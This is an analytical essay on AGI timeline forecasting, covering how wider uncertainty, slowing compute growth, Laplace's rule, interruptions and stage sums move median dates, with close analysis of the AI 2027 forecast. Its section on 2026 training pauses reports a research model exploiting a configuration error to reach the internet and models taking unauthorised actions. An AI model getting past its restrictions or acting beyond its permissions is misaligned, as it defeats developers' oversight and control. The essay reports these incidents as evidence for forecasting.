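### Knowing that present compute has not sufficed

A bell curve over the amount of compute AGI needs normally puts some probability on amounts that companies have already used. Since AGI has not arrived, the forecaster should remove most of that probability and scale up the rest. Removing probability from only the low end moves the median later, and the shift is larger for a wider curve because it has more probability to remove.

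Cotra did this in 2020. She gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, which is about what AlphaStar had used, and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the upper end. AlphaStar had cost only about a million dollars to train, and she reasoned that companies would have spent much more if a somewhat larger run could produce transformative AI. The correction removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor, 10% in the short-horizon anchor, and less than 5% in each of the others.

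The effect can be larger when the central estimate is close to present compute. Suppose a forecaster's bell curve for the compute AGI needs is centred three orders of magnitude above present compute. The table gives illustrative figures for what happens when she removes everything below present compute and rescales the rest, using four different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Share removed | Median requirement after the cut-off | Chance that the next order of magnitude suffices |
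|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 7% | 3.2 | 10% |
| 4 | 23% | 4.2 | 11% |
| 6 | 31% | 5.4 | 9% |

Almost none of the narrow curve lies below present compute, so the cut-off leaves its median at 3.0 orders of magnitude above the present level. With a standard deviation of 6, nearly a third of the curve lies below present compute, and removing that part moves the median to 5.4. The difference comes from the spread alone, because all four forecasters began with the same central estimate. The less certain forecasters end up with later medians, but they also give AGI a much better chance of arriving within the next order of magnitude.

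The number of years that wider uncertainty adds to the median depends on how fast computing power grows. If it grows by one order of magnitude a year, the medians for standard deviations of 1 and 6 are 2.4 years apart. At the 0.39 orders of magnitude a year that Cotra assumed, they would be six years apart. Both gaps are much smaller than the two decades between the forecasts of some insiders and generalists.

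Forecasters can also easily apply the correction twice. One who says today that AGI probably needs three orders of magnitude more compute already knows that present systems are not AGI, and may have taken that into account. The cut-off applies to estimates made without that knowledge, such as one derived from the brain. Even then, a sharp cut-off makes sense only if companies have made good use of the compute they have. If a better training method could produce AGI from a training run of today's size, some of the probability below the cut-off should stay.

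Applying the cut-off to Cotra's distribution again today would barely change the median. If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year since GPT-3, it will be near 10³⁰ FLOP, in 2020 terms, by the start of 2027. That is well above the centre of the lifetime anchor, but she gave that anchor only a 5% weight. Removing it would shift the median slightly, leaving it within the medium-horizon estimates.

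### What slowing growth does to the median

If compute grows quickly for a few years and slowly afterwards, high requirements take much longer to reach than low ones. The distribution over dates then has a long right tail, even if the distribution over requirements is symmetric. This tail does not necessarily make the median later.

Let *T*(*r*) be the date on which compute reaches a requirement *r*. As long as compute keeps growing, a higher requirement means a later date. There is a 50% chance that the requirement is at or below its median, so there is a 50% chance that compute reaches the requirement by *T*(median requirement). The median date is therefore *T*(median requirement), however unevenly compute grows, but the mean date can differ from *T*(mean requirement).

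If AGI's compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six orders of magnitude, and compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the median and mean waits are both three years. If growth falls to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after four years, the mean rises to 3.8 years but the median stays at three, because compute reaches the median requirement a year before the slowdown starts.

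A slowdown in the growth of computing power moves the median forecast only if the median requirement is above the level reached when the slowdown begins. Greater uncertainty can raise the median requirement above that level. The table assumes that the probability is spread evenly over the next 10, 12 or 16 orders of magnitude of computing power, and counts from the start of 2027.

| Requirement spread over the next | Chance within 4 years | Median if growth stays at 1 a year | Median if growth falls to 0.3 after 4 years |
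|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 40% | 2032 | 2034 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 33% | 2033 | 2037 |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 25% | 2035 | 2044 |

The median requirements are 5, 6 and 8 orders of magnitude away, but computing power grows by only four before the slowdown. With steady growth, widening the range from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude moves the median forecast three years later. With the slowdown, the same widening moves it ten years later, because each order of magnitude beyond the fourth takes more than three years instead of one.

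These forecasters also disagree about the next four years, which explains part of the gap between their medians. To isolate the effect of the tail, suppose that two forecasters both give a 40% chance that the requirement falls within the next four orders of magnitude. One spreads the other 60% evenly over the next six orders of magnitude, and the other spreads it over the next twelve. Their median requirements are then 5 and 6 orders of magnitude away. With steady growth, their median dates are a year apart. With the slowdown, they are a little over three years apart, in 2034 and 2037. Slowing growth can therefore make a small difference in the tail noticeable in the median dates, though in this example the gap is years rather than decades.

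A slowdown in the growth of effective compute would delay reaching Cotra's higher anchors much more than her lower ones. If effective compute stands at 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms at the start of 2027 and keeps growing tenfold a year, it reaches the central value of the medium-horizon anchor in 2031, the long-horizon anchor in 2034 and the evolution anchor in 2038. If growth falls to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after four years, those dates become 2032, 2041 and 2054.

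### "This decade or much later"

Dwarkesh Patel and Benjamin Todd have each argued that AGI will probably come either by about 2030 or much later. Companies have been increasing training compute far faster than the economy grows, and they will run into limits on money, chips and electricity. After that, progress has to come mainly from better algorithms, so the chance of AGI in any given year drops. This view is compatible with a median outside this decade. Patel, for example, gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar job. Forethought reproduces a right-skewed distribution that Todd drew as an illustration and Patel then adopted as roughly his own.

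The forecast in the middle row of the table above has this shape. Its forecaster gives AGI a chance of about 8% a year until the start of 2031 and 2.5% a year afterwards. She puts a one-in-three chance on AGI arriving in the first four years, and the same chance on the 13 years after them. Cotra's 2022 forecast implies a similar but later drop, from almost 4% a year from 2036 to 2040 to 1% a year in the 2040s.

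The argument implies a high yearly chance of AGI followed by a low one. It gives no reason for the second, distant peak that the slogan suggests. "Much later" is also the weaker half of the claim, because it depends on how much more compute AGI needs than is available in 2030. Someone confident that AGI needs only a little more would expect it in the early 2030s, even if compute grows slowly.

Forecasters who accept the slowdown can still reject the conclusion if they think AI will speed up research enough to make up for scarcer compute. In most of AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, software contributed more to progress towards AGI than training compute did.

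### Whether growth will slow by about 2030

The argument that growth in raw compute will slow is mostly arithmetic. If training compute grows 3.6 times a year while its price halves every two and a half years, the cost of the largest training run must rise about 2.7 times a year, ignoring any change in how long runs last. At that rate, a run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion in five years. In under six years, the cost would pass Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which is roughly $300 billion for the United States. Revenue can't pay for such growth indefinitely. AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1 times annually, would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031 if that trend continued.

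The group saw a significant chance that growth would soon slow because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Lowering its projections for the leading company's compute and research staff moved the model's date for a superhuman coder about a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo gave another reason progress might slow, even while budgets are still growing. From 2024, companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, and he thought this plausibly explained the recent acceleration. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

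Earlier predictions of a slowdown are a reason for caution. Cotra expected the rapid growth in training compute to slow after 2025, but the Epoch AI figures that Crox used, which include companies' plans, still show it growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. The November evidence that led Kokotajlo's group to move its forecasts earlier also pointed to faster progress.

The size of a slowdown is even less certain than its date. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips would still add about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms, at their recent pace, would add 0.48. The total of 0.6 is twice the rate assumed in the table, and the three medians would move from 2034, 2037 and 2044 to 2032, 2034 and 2037. Growth would fall to 0.3 only if algorithmic progress also slowed sharply, which could happen because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A forecaster who relies on the slower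 rate is therefore predicting both that budgets will stop growing and that algorithmic progress will slow sharply, and there is less evidence for the second prediction.

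## Uncertain yearly odds, interruptions and the chance that AGI never comes

Some forecasters estimate the chance that AGI arrives in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, without asking what AGI requires. In the last section, a forecaster lowered that chance from about 8% a year to 2.5% because she expected computing power to grow more slowly. The yearly chance can also fall when nothing in the world changes, because for a forecaster who is unsure how hard AGI is, each year that passes without it is evidence that it is hard.

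### When the yearly chance is itself uncertain

If AGI has a known chance *p* of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. With *p* at 10.5%, this falls to one half after 6.2 years, which is the median wait.

Suppose instead that a forecaster sees two possibilities, an easy one in which AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year and a hard one in which it has a 1% chance. If she thinks them equally likely, her chance for the first year is again 10.5%, but her median wait is 10.4 years. (These rates are illustrations, not estimates.)

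The difference arises because she learns from each year that passes without AGI. Such a year has an 80% chance of happening if AGI is easy and a 99% chance if it is hard, so each one raises her probability that AGI is hard and lowers her probability that it will arrive the next year.

| Years passed without AGI | Weight on the easy possibility | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
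| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Uncertainty lengthens the tail of her forecast far more than it moves the median. Her 90th percentile is 160 years away, compared with 21 years for someone who knows that the yearly chance is 10.5%.

As long as the first-year chance stays fixed and the median is more than a year away, uncertainty about *p* can only make the median later. After ten years, the chance that AGI has still not arrived is 11% in the easy case and 90% in the hard one, which average to 51%. If *p* is known to be 10.5%, that chance is 33%. As before, the result depends on keeping the first-year chance fixed. A forecaster who had to summarize the range from 1% to 20% as a single number might instead choose the geometric mean, about 4.5%, which gives a median of 15 years. Accounting for the uncertainty would then make her median almost five years earlier, because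 it would more than double her first-year chance.

Small changes in the weights can also move the median a lot, so two people can almost agree about next year and still have medians nine years apart. If the forecaster gives the easy possibility 40% instead of 50%, her first-year chance falls only to 8.6%, but her median moves from 10.4 years to about 19. The lower first-year chance explains little of this, since a known yearly chance of 8.6% gives a median of 7.7 years. Most of the delay arises because the easy possibility has contributed nearly all of its 40 percentage points before the total reaches 50%. After 15 years the chance of arrival is 47%, and the last three points take another four years.

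The forecast of someone who began with even weights would also change quickly if AGI failed to appear. After five years without it, her median would be about 40 years away instead of 10.

This assumes she observes only whether AGI has arrived. Real forecasters also see how fast AI is improving, and a year of rapid progress can be evidence for the easy possibility even if it ends without AGI. During 2026, Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts earlier for that reason.

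### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event using only how often it has happened. In his example, the sunrise, he began by treating every daily chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and showed that after *N* sunrises in a row the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By the same rule, an event that has failed to happen *n* times in a row has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next time.

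*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. It counted from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020, researchers had tried for 64 years without success, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance for the next year. The chance of 16 more years without success was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%. That left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

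By the same formula, the chance of no AGI in the next *k* years is 65/(65 + *k*), so the 10th percentile is 7 years away, the median 65 and the 90th percentile 585. Someone who knew that the chance was exactly 1/66 every year would have put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 22%, almost the same as under Laplace's rule, but the median only 45 years away. The 20-year difference between the medians comes entirely from uncertainty about the yearly chance.

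Davidson had two main objections to using the rule for AGI. First, the rule implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, though ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. A forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. Second, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of what counts as one attempt. Counting every two years as an attempt, instead of every year, lowers the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 83%, and counting every month raises it to 99%.

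### Davidson's alternative

Davidson kept learning from failure but replaced Laplace's starting assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster can choose. They are the chance of success on the first attempt, the date from which to count attempts, the definition of an attempt, and the number of "virtual successes", *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds her initial estimate. The name reflects that *v* works as if she had seen that many successes before the count began. If the first attempt has a 1/*N* chance of success, then after *n* failures the next has a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

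A low *v* means the forecaster is very unsure of her initial estimate, so failures change it quickly. If she starts at 1/100, 50 failures lower her estimate to 1/105 when *v* is 10, to 1/150 when *v* is 1 and to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1. Counting from 1956, three forecasters with these values of *v* would have given AGI a 14%, 9% and 2% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2036. The least certain forecaster became the most sceptical, although all three gave the same chance for the first year. Davidson preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1 because he thought more extreme values would make forecasters learn far too much or far too little from failure.

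He considered the first-attempt chance the most important input and the hardest to estimate. He listed 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects that had succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures this list left out. He also used a study of notable mathematical conjectures, in which an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. He settled on a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and called all this evidence fairly weak.

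With a starting chance that low, 64 years without AGI are unsurprising and barely change the estimate. They lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364 when *v* is 1, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036, and that anyone who gave that less than about a 5% chance was relying mostly on a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

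His central inputs gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted each calendar year as one attempt. He also tried counting an attempt as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power of the largest training run. These gave higher central estimates, 8% and 15%, because both quantities were growing quickly, so each year would contain many more attempts. The chance per calendar year can then rise even though the chance per attempt still falls with each failure.

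A falling yearly chance also implies, implausibly, that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. Davidson tested models in which researchers must achieve several independent goals to reach AGI. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for decades and then slowly declines. He set each model to give a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research, and found that after about 35 years the models' yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

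For his overall estimate, he gave 30% weight to each of the three ways of counting attempts and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, so his median was later than 2100.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson excluded evidence about how close AI was to AGI because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. Given the progress since then, the omission now seems to make them too low, which looks like a more serious error. His 2023 model, which did use such evidence, gave a much earlier median.

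### Adjusting a median for "never"

Davidson's overall distribution includes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, but many published medians leave such cases out. They are conditional forecasts, which assume that AGI arrives eventually, or by some deadline. An unconditional forecast also counts the futures in which it doesn't.

If a forecaster gives AGI a chance *q* of arriving before 2100, her overall median is the date by which her total probability of AGI reaches 50%. This is the 0.5/*q* point of her conditional distribution, which assumes AGI arrives before 2100. With *q* at 80%, it is the 62.5th percentile. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an expert panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050 and a 75th percentile of 2065. The 62.5th percentile is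 halfway between the 50th and the 75th, so linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057.

The table applies the same conditional dates to other values of *q*.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional percentile needed | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 2050 |
| 90% | 56th | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5th | 2057 |
| 67% | 75th | 2065 |
| 50% | 100th | 2100 |

The 2057 figure is also approximate because the panel's 80%, 2050 and 2065 are medians of answers to separate questions, and the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the others.

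It makes no difference to a median before 2100 whether the remaining 20% is for "never" or for the 22nd century. It does matter whether a median includes that 20%. The panel's 2050 looks slightly earlier than the 2052 in Cotra's 2020 report, but hers already counted a 22% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100. The comparable date for the panel is 2057. (The two forecasts also define their milestones differently.)

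How much a chance of "never" delays the median depends on the rest of the distribution. For a lognormal, a 20% chance of "never" multiplies the median wait by exp(0.32σ), which is 1.17 for σ = 0.5 and 1.61 for σ = 1.5. If the median wait assuming AGI arrives is four years, this adds between eight months and two and a half years. If it is 24 years, this adds between four and 15 years. Omitting "never" therefore shifts a typical insider's forecast by much less than a typical generalist's, unless the insider thinks "never" much more likely than the generalist does.

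### Forecasts that assume no interruptions

A forecaster can also leave out events that would delay AGI without preventing it. In the main chart they published with *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. They also gave separate "all-things-considered" forecasts that included outside factors. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 in the more detailed of his two models and 2030 all things considered. Jurkovic's medians were 2027 and 2028.

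Schwarz describes a similar adjustment at FutureSearch, which moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033. The main reasons were possible government intervention, a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the chance that AI companies would stumble or fail to make superhuman coders their first priority.

The adjustments in all-things-considered forecasts reflect possible interruptions, but also doubts about the models and the weight given to each. Jurkovic's all-things-considered 90th percentile was 2040, between the 2033 and 2044 given by his two models. If he had only added possible delays to the more detailed model, which gave 2044, the date could not have become earlier.

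AI Futures Project's forecasts since August 2026 also leave out such delays. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for them, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed no delays. The group considers a forecast conditional on no such delays more informative. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. But unless a forecaster thinks interruptions are very unlikely, the date by which she gives AGI an even chance of existing is later than the median of her conditional forecast.

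### Training pauses in 2026

Companies briefly interrupted their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it had paused one part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI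 training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But pauses of a few weeks at individual companies would move a median forecast by weeks at most. They are also ambiguous evidence about timelines, since they show that companies will sometimes stop, but they happened because AI systems had become capable enough to get past their restrictions, which could point to earlier AGI.

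### How interruptions lengthen the tail

A pause of known length delays every later date by the same amount. The risk of a future pause barely changes the early percentiles but makes the late ones much later, because a project that takes 20 years has far more time to be interrupted than one that takes two.

The table shows this for a known 10.5% chance of AGI in each year of work. The second row adds a 5% chance each year that a ten-year halt begins, so the chance of at least one halt before AGI is about one in three. The third row adds a 2% chance each year that work stops for good. The rates are again illustrative, and the figures are waits in years.

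| Risk of interruption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.2 | 21 |
| 5% a year, ten-year halt | 1 | 8.0 | 34 |
| 2% a year, permanent stop | 1 | 6.8 | never |

In the third row, the chance that AGI ever arrives is 84%, so there is no date by which it has a 90% chance of arriving. The median is only about half a year later than it would be without the risk.

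The same risk has a much larger effect on a slower forecast. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 23 years without interruptions and 35 years with the 2% yearly risk of a permanent stop. Even if an insider and a generalist agree on that risk, including it can move their medians another decade apart.

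## Adding up uncertain stages: the AI 2027 forecast

Outside interruptions delay a project. Uncertainty about how long the project's stages will take can also make its median finishing date later, even if the median for each stage stays the same.

Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently takes 4, 6 or 9 months with equal chance. The nine equally likely totals are 8, 10, 10, 12, 13, 13, 15, 15 and 18 months, so the median total is 13. If the uncertainty widens so that each stage takes 2, 6 or 18 months with equal chance, the totals are 4, 8, 8, 12, 20, 20, 24, 24 and 36. The median for each stage is still 6 months, but the median total rises to 20.

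The median total rises because the wider distribution is skewed. A quick stage takes four months less than the median and a slow one takes twelve months more, so a project with one of each finishes late. If the planner instead widens her estimates by the same number of months in each direction, from 3, 6 or 9 to 1, 6 or 11, a quick stage cancels out a slow one and the median total stays at 12 months. Wider uncertainty about sequential stages therefore delays the median when the spread is proportional, but not when it is symmetric in months.

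### Requirements and alternative routes

Researchers can also work on several problems at once. AGI then arrives when the last problem is solved if it requires all of them, or when the first is solved if any one is enough. The table gives the median wait in months for the same two stages.

| How the stages combine | Each takes 4, 6 or 9 | Each takes 2, 6 or 18 |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 13 | 20 |
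| At the same time, both needed | 9 | 18 |
| At the same time, either is enough | 4 | 2 |

In five of the nine combinations, at least one stage takes the longest possible time, so the median is the longest time when both stages are needed. Five combinations also include at least one stage that takes the shortest time, so the median is the shortest time when either stage is enough. Widening has this effect even with the symmetric estimates, where it moves the median from 9 to 11 months if both stages are needed and from 3 months to 1 if either is enough.

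This effect also grows with the number of stages. Suppose researchers are working on seven independent problems at once, each with a lognormal wait whose median is six years. If AGI requires all seven solutions, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lengthens the median wait from 11.6 years to 22.3. If it requires any one of them, the same increase shortens the median wait from 3.1 years to 1.6.

Whether uncertainty moves a forecaster's median earlier or later therefore depends on what she thinks AGI requires. Daniel Kokotajlo described two possible routes to AGI in his notes on the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model. He considered two weaknesses of current AI especially plausible obstacles: it cannot keep learning on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. If AGI requires researchers to fix both, uncertainty about either one pushes the median later. But he also thought that scaled-up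 versions of current systems might automate AI research without either advance, for example by pooling what thousands of deployed copies learn. Uncertainty about that second route makes early arrival more likely.

All these effects shrink if the stages tend to run fast or slow together. In the extreme case, both stages of the small project are quick, both are average or both are slow. The possible totals are then 8, 12 and 18 months before widening the uncertainty and 4, 12 and 36 months after, so the median stays at 12. Real stages probably fall between this case and full independence, since a general slowdown in AI would delay most of them.

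### How the forecast worked

The technical supplement to *AI 2027* is a rare practical example of these effects, because several forecasters put their own numbers into the same model. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was then a part-time intern at METR, published it in April 2025, along with estimates by FutureSearch forecasters.

AI 2027 forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

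The model that Lifland trusted more, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared AI systems with human experts. The forecaster estimates when AI will "saturate" the test, meaning that it matches the best human on tasks that take about eight hours, and then estimates seven gaps between that achievement and a superhuman coder. Each gap leads to a strictly harder milestone than the last, so AI must cross them in order, and the model adds up the times.

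The gaps are in months of progress at the 2024 pace. To convert them to calendar time, the model speeds up research as AI becomes more useful. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The model also halves the growth of training compute from 2029 if no superhuman coder has arrived by then, which slows progress. It then subtracts a few months because companies have better systems internally than they have released.

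The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap in months, with the 80% interval in brackets.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
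| Feedback loops | The same from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | All this with 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
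| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

The model turned these inputs into a distribution of dates for each forecaster. Each forecaster then adjusted their distribution for factors outside the model to get an overall forecast.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model median | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Model 80% interval | 2025 to after 2050 | 2025 to 2044 | 2026 to after 2050 |
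| Overall median | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Overall 80% interval | 2026 to after 2050 | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to after 2050 |

### Later, but not because of wider intervals

The overall forecasts look like a clear example of wider uncertainty pushing the median later. The three 10th percentiles are within a year of each other, but FutureSearch's median is three years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's, as if FutureSearch differed only in being less sure about the later years.

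FutureSearch forecast a later date than Lifland because it expected the work to take longer, not because it was more uncertain. Its median is larger than Lifland's on six of the seven gaps, and more than three times as large on engineering complexity and feedback loops. Its intervals are proportionately narrower on all seven. On cost and speed, for example, Lifland's 90th percentile is 48 times his 10th, while FutureSearch's is 8 times its 10th. The proportional widths are nearly equal on parallel projects and on the catch-all category "other gaps", and far apart on the remaining five.

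Adding up the columns shows the difference more clearly. The totals below would be the exact percentiles of the combined gap if all seven gaps were always short or long together.

| Sum over the seven gaps, in months | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentiles | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Medians | 43 | 33 | 75 |
| 90th percentiles | 295 | 220 | 245 |

FutureSearch's total is more than twice Lifland's at the 10th percentile and 1.8 times his at the median, but smaller than his at the 90th. If FutureSearch's distribution were wider, its total would instead exceed his by more towards the tail. Much of the reversal comes from the time horizon, for which Lifland's 90th percentile was 144 months and FutureSearch's was 48.

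The model draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7 rather than 1, so their spread raises each forecast's median total above the sum of its medians. In a rough calculation that treats every gap as lognormal, with its published median and the σ implied by its interval, Lifland's median total is about 52 months, almost a quarter more than the sum of his medians. FutureSearch's is about 88 months, a sixth more than its sum.

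Lifland's intervals are wider than FutureSearch's. Swapping the widths in the same calculation would lower Lifland's median total by three or four months and raise FutureSearch's by about seven months, to 95. The gap between the two totals therefore comes entirely from their different stage medians, and Lifland's wider intervals slightly narrow it.

The size of the difference is uncertain because most of FutureSearch's published medians are higher than its intervals imply. Lifland and Jurkovic say the model treats all the gaps except the time horizon as lognormals, in which case each median should be the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval. For feedback loops, the interval implies a median of about 10 months, but the stated median is 18.3. If the intervals are more reliable than the stated medians, FutureSearch's medians add up to 55 months instead of 75. That is still more than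 Lifland's 43, and FutureSearch's intervals are narrower than his either way.

The gap estimates show that FutureSearch's distribution was no wider than Lifland's, at least for the part of the forecast they cover. The rounded dates alone could not show whether FutureSearch had a wider distribution or just expected longer waits.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

Schwarz, who took part in the FutureSearch forecast, explained the disagreement by comparing his group's medians with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's. They differed most on feedback loops (14 months), unforeseen gaps (10 months), engineering complexity (8 months), and cost and speed (7 months).

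Feedback was the main point of dispute. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time. AI agents checked 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and much of the agents' success came from adjusting initial settings until the score improved. Most real projects have no such score. FutureSearch doubted that skills learned with constant feedback would carry over to work where goals are vague and colleagues want different things. Schwarz added that it is hard to see how a company could train AI in much less than six months to do a task that takes a person six months, because people may need that long to produce the training examples or check the results.

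Lifland based his estimate for engineering complexity on METR's tasks, which suggested that the amount of code AI can handle grows in proportion to the length of task it can complete. Handling a larger codebase would therefore require only a couple more doublings of task length. He estimated they would take about six months, then halved that figure because nothing else about the task would be getting harder. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million is a different kind of problem from making a small change, and that AI might need artificial training examples that would be very hard to generate.

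On cost, Lifland and Jurkovic relied partly on Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance had been falling about fiftyfold a year. FutureSearch expected a rate closer to tenfold. It estimated that a thirtyfold reduction would take 10.5 months at the fiftyfold rate, and that a 900-fold reduction, enough for 30 times the workers at 30 times the speed, would take about three years at the tenfold rate. These two estimates are close to FutureSearch's median and 90th percentile, respectively.

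The extra time for unforeseen gaps mostly covered communication. Even when people choose the research direction, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part, and how to put the results together.

These are all specific claims about what makes software engineering hard, not appeals to ignorance. Lifland shared some of the worries. In his notes on feedback, he wrote that progress on tasks that are easy to check had repeatedly surprised him, while the practical effects had been smaller than he would have expected. He treated these difficulties as a tail risk, with a 90th percentile of 45 months, whereas FutureSearch treated them as the most likely outcome, with a median of 18 months. Every one of FutureSearch's medians lies inside Lifland's 80% interval for the same gap.

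*Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) gives further reasons, from outside the model, to expect a later date. Experiments can take weeks or months however fast the coder is. AI companies may care more about consumer revenue than about automating their own research. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay also point out that if AI takes longer to develop, governments have longer to intervene, so a forecaster who expects slower progress also has reason to expect more interruptions.

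The forecasters don't yet know who was right about the gaps, and Lifland's later forecasts have supported both sides. In December 2025, his median for an automated coder was mid-2032, close to FutureSearch's date for a superhuman coder. In the November 2026 update, he and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which fits Jurkovic's date better.

### A real spread effect: RE-Bench

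One input to the model does show a spread effect, but the difference is between the two insiders, Lifland and Jurkovic. Lifland and FutureSearch gave the same 80% interval for when RE-Bench would be saturated, September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's interval began only a month earlier, in August 2025, but ended more than four years earlier, in November 2026.

All three described these forecasts as lognormal, so the 10th and 90th percentiles determine each median. Counted from the beginning of April 2025, Lifland's percentiles are 5 and 69 months away, which puts his median 18.6 months away, in October 2026. Jurkovic's are 4 and 19 months away, which puts his median 8.7 months away, in December 2025. If Lifland had kept his 10th percentile but used Jurkovic's ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles, his median would have been in February 2026. Lifland's wider spread therefore accounts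 for nearly eight of the ten months between the two medians.

The forecasters first fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far. The best AI system in spring 2025 scored about 0.6, and the curve reached the saturation threshold of 1.5 sometime in 2026. Lifland thought the curve did not include enough uncertainty, so he replaced this result with his own estimate. His median stayed within the curve's range, but his wider interval had a long tail. The model then added this stage to seven others. As in the project with two stages, a longer tail on one stage can delay the median of the total even if that stage's median hardly moves.

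This explains only part of the difference between the two insiders' final medians. Jurkovic's medians for the seven gaps also add up to ten months less than Lifland's, mainly because he expected AI to cope sooner with poor feedback and unforeseen problems.

### How much uncertainty added to the medians

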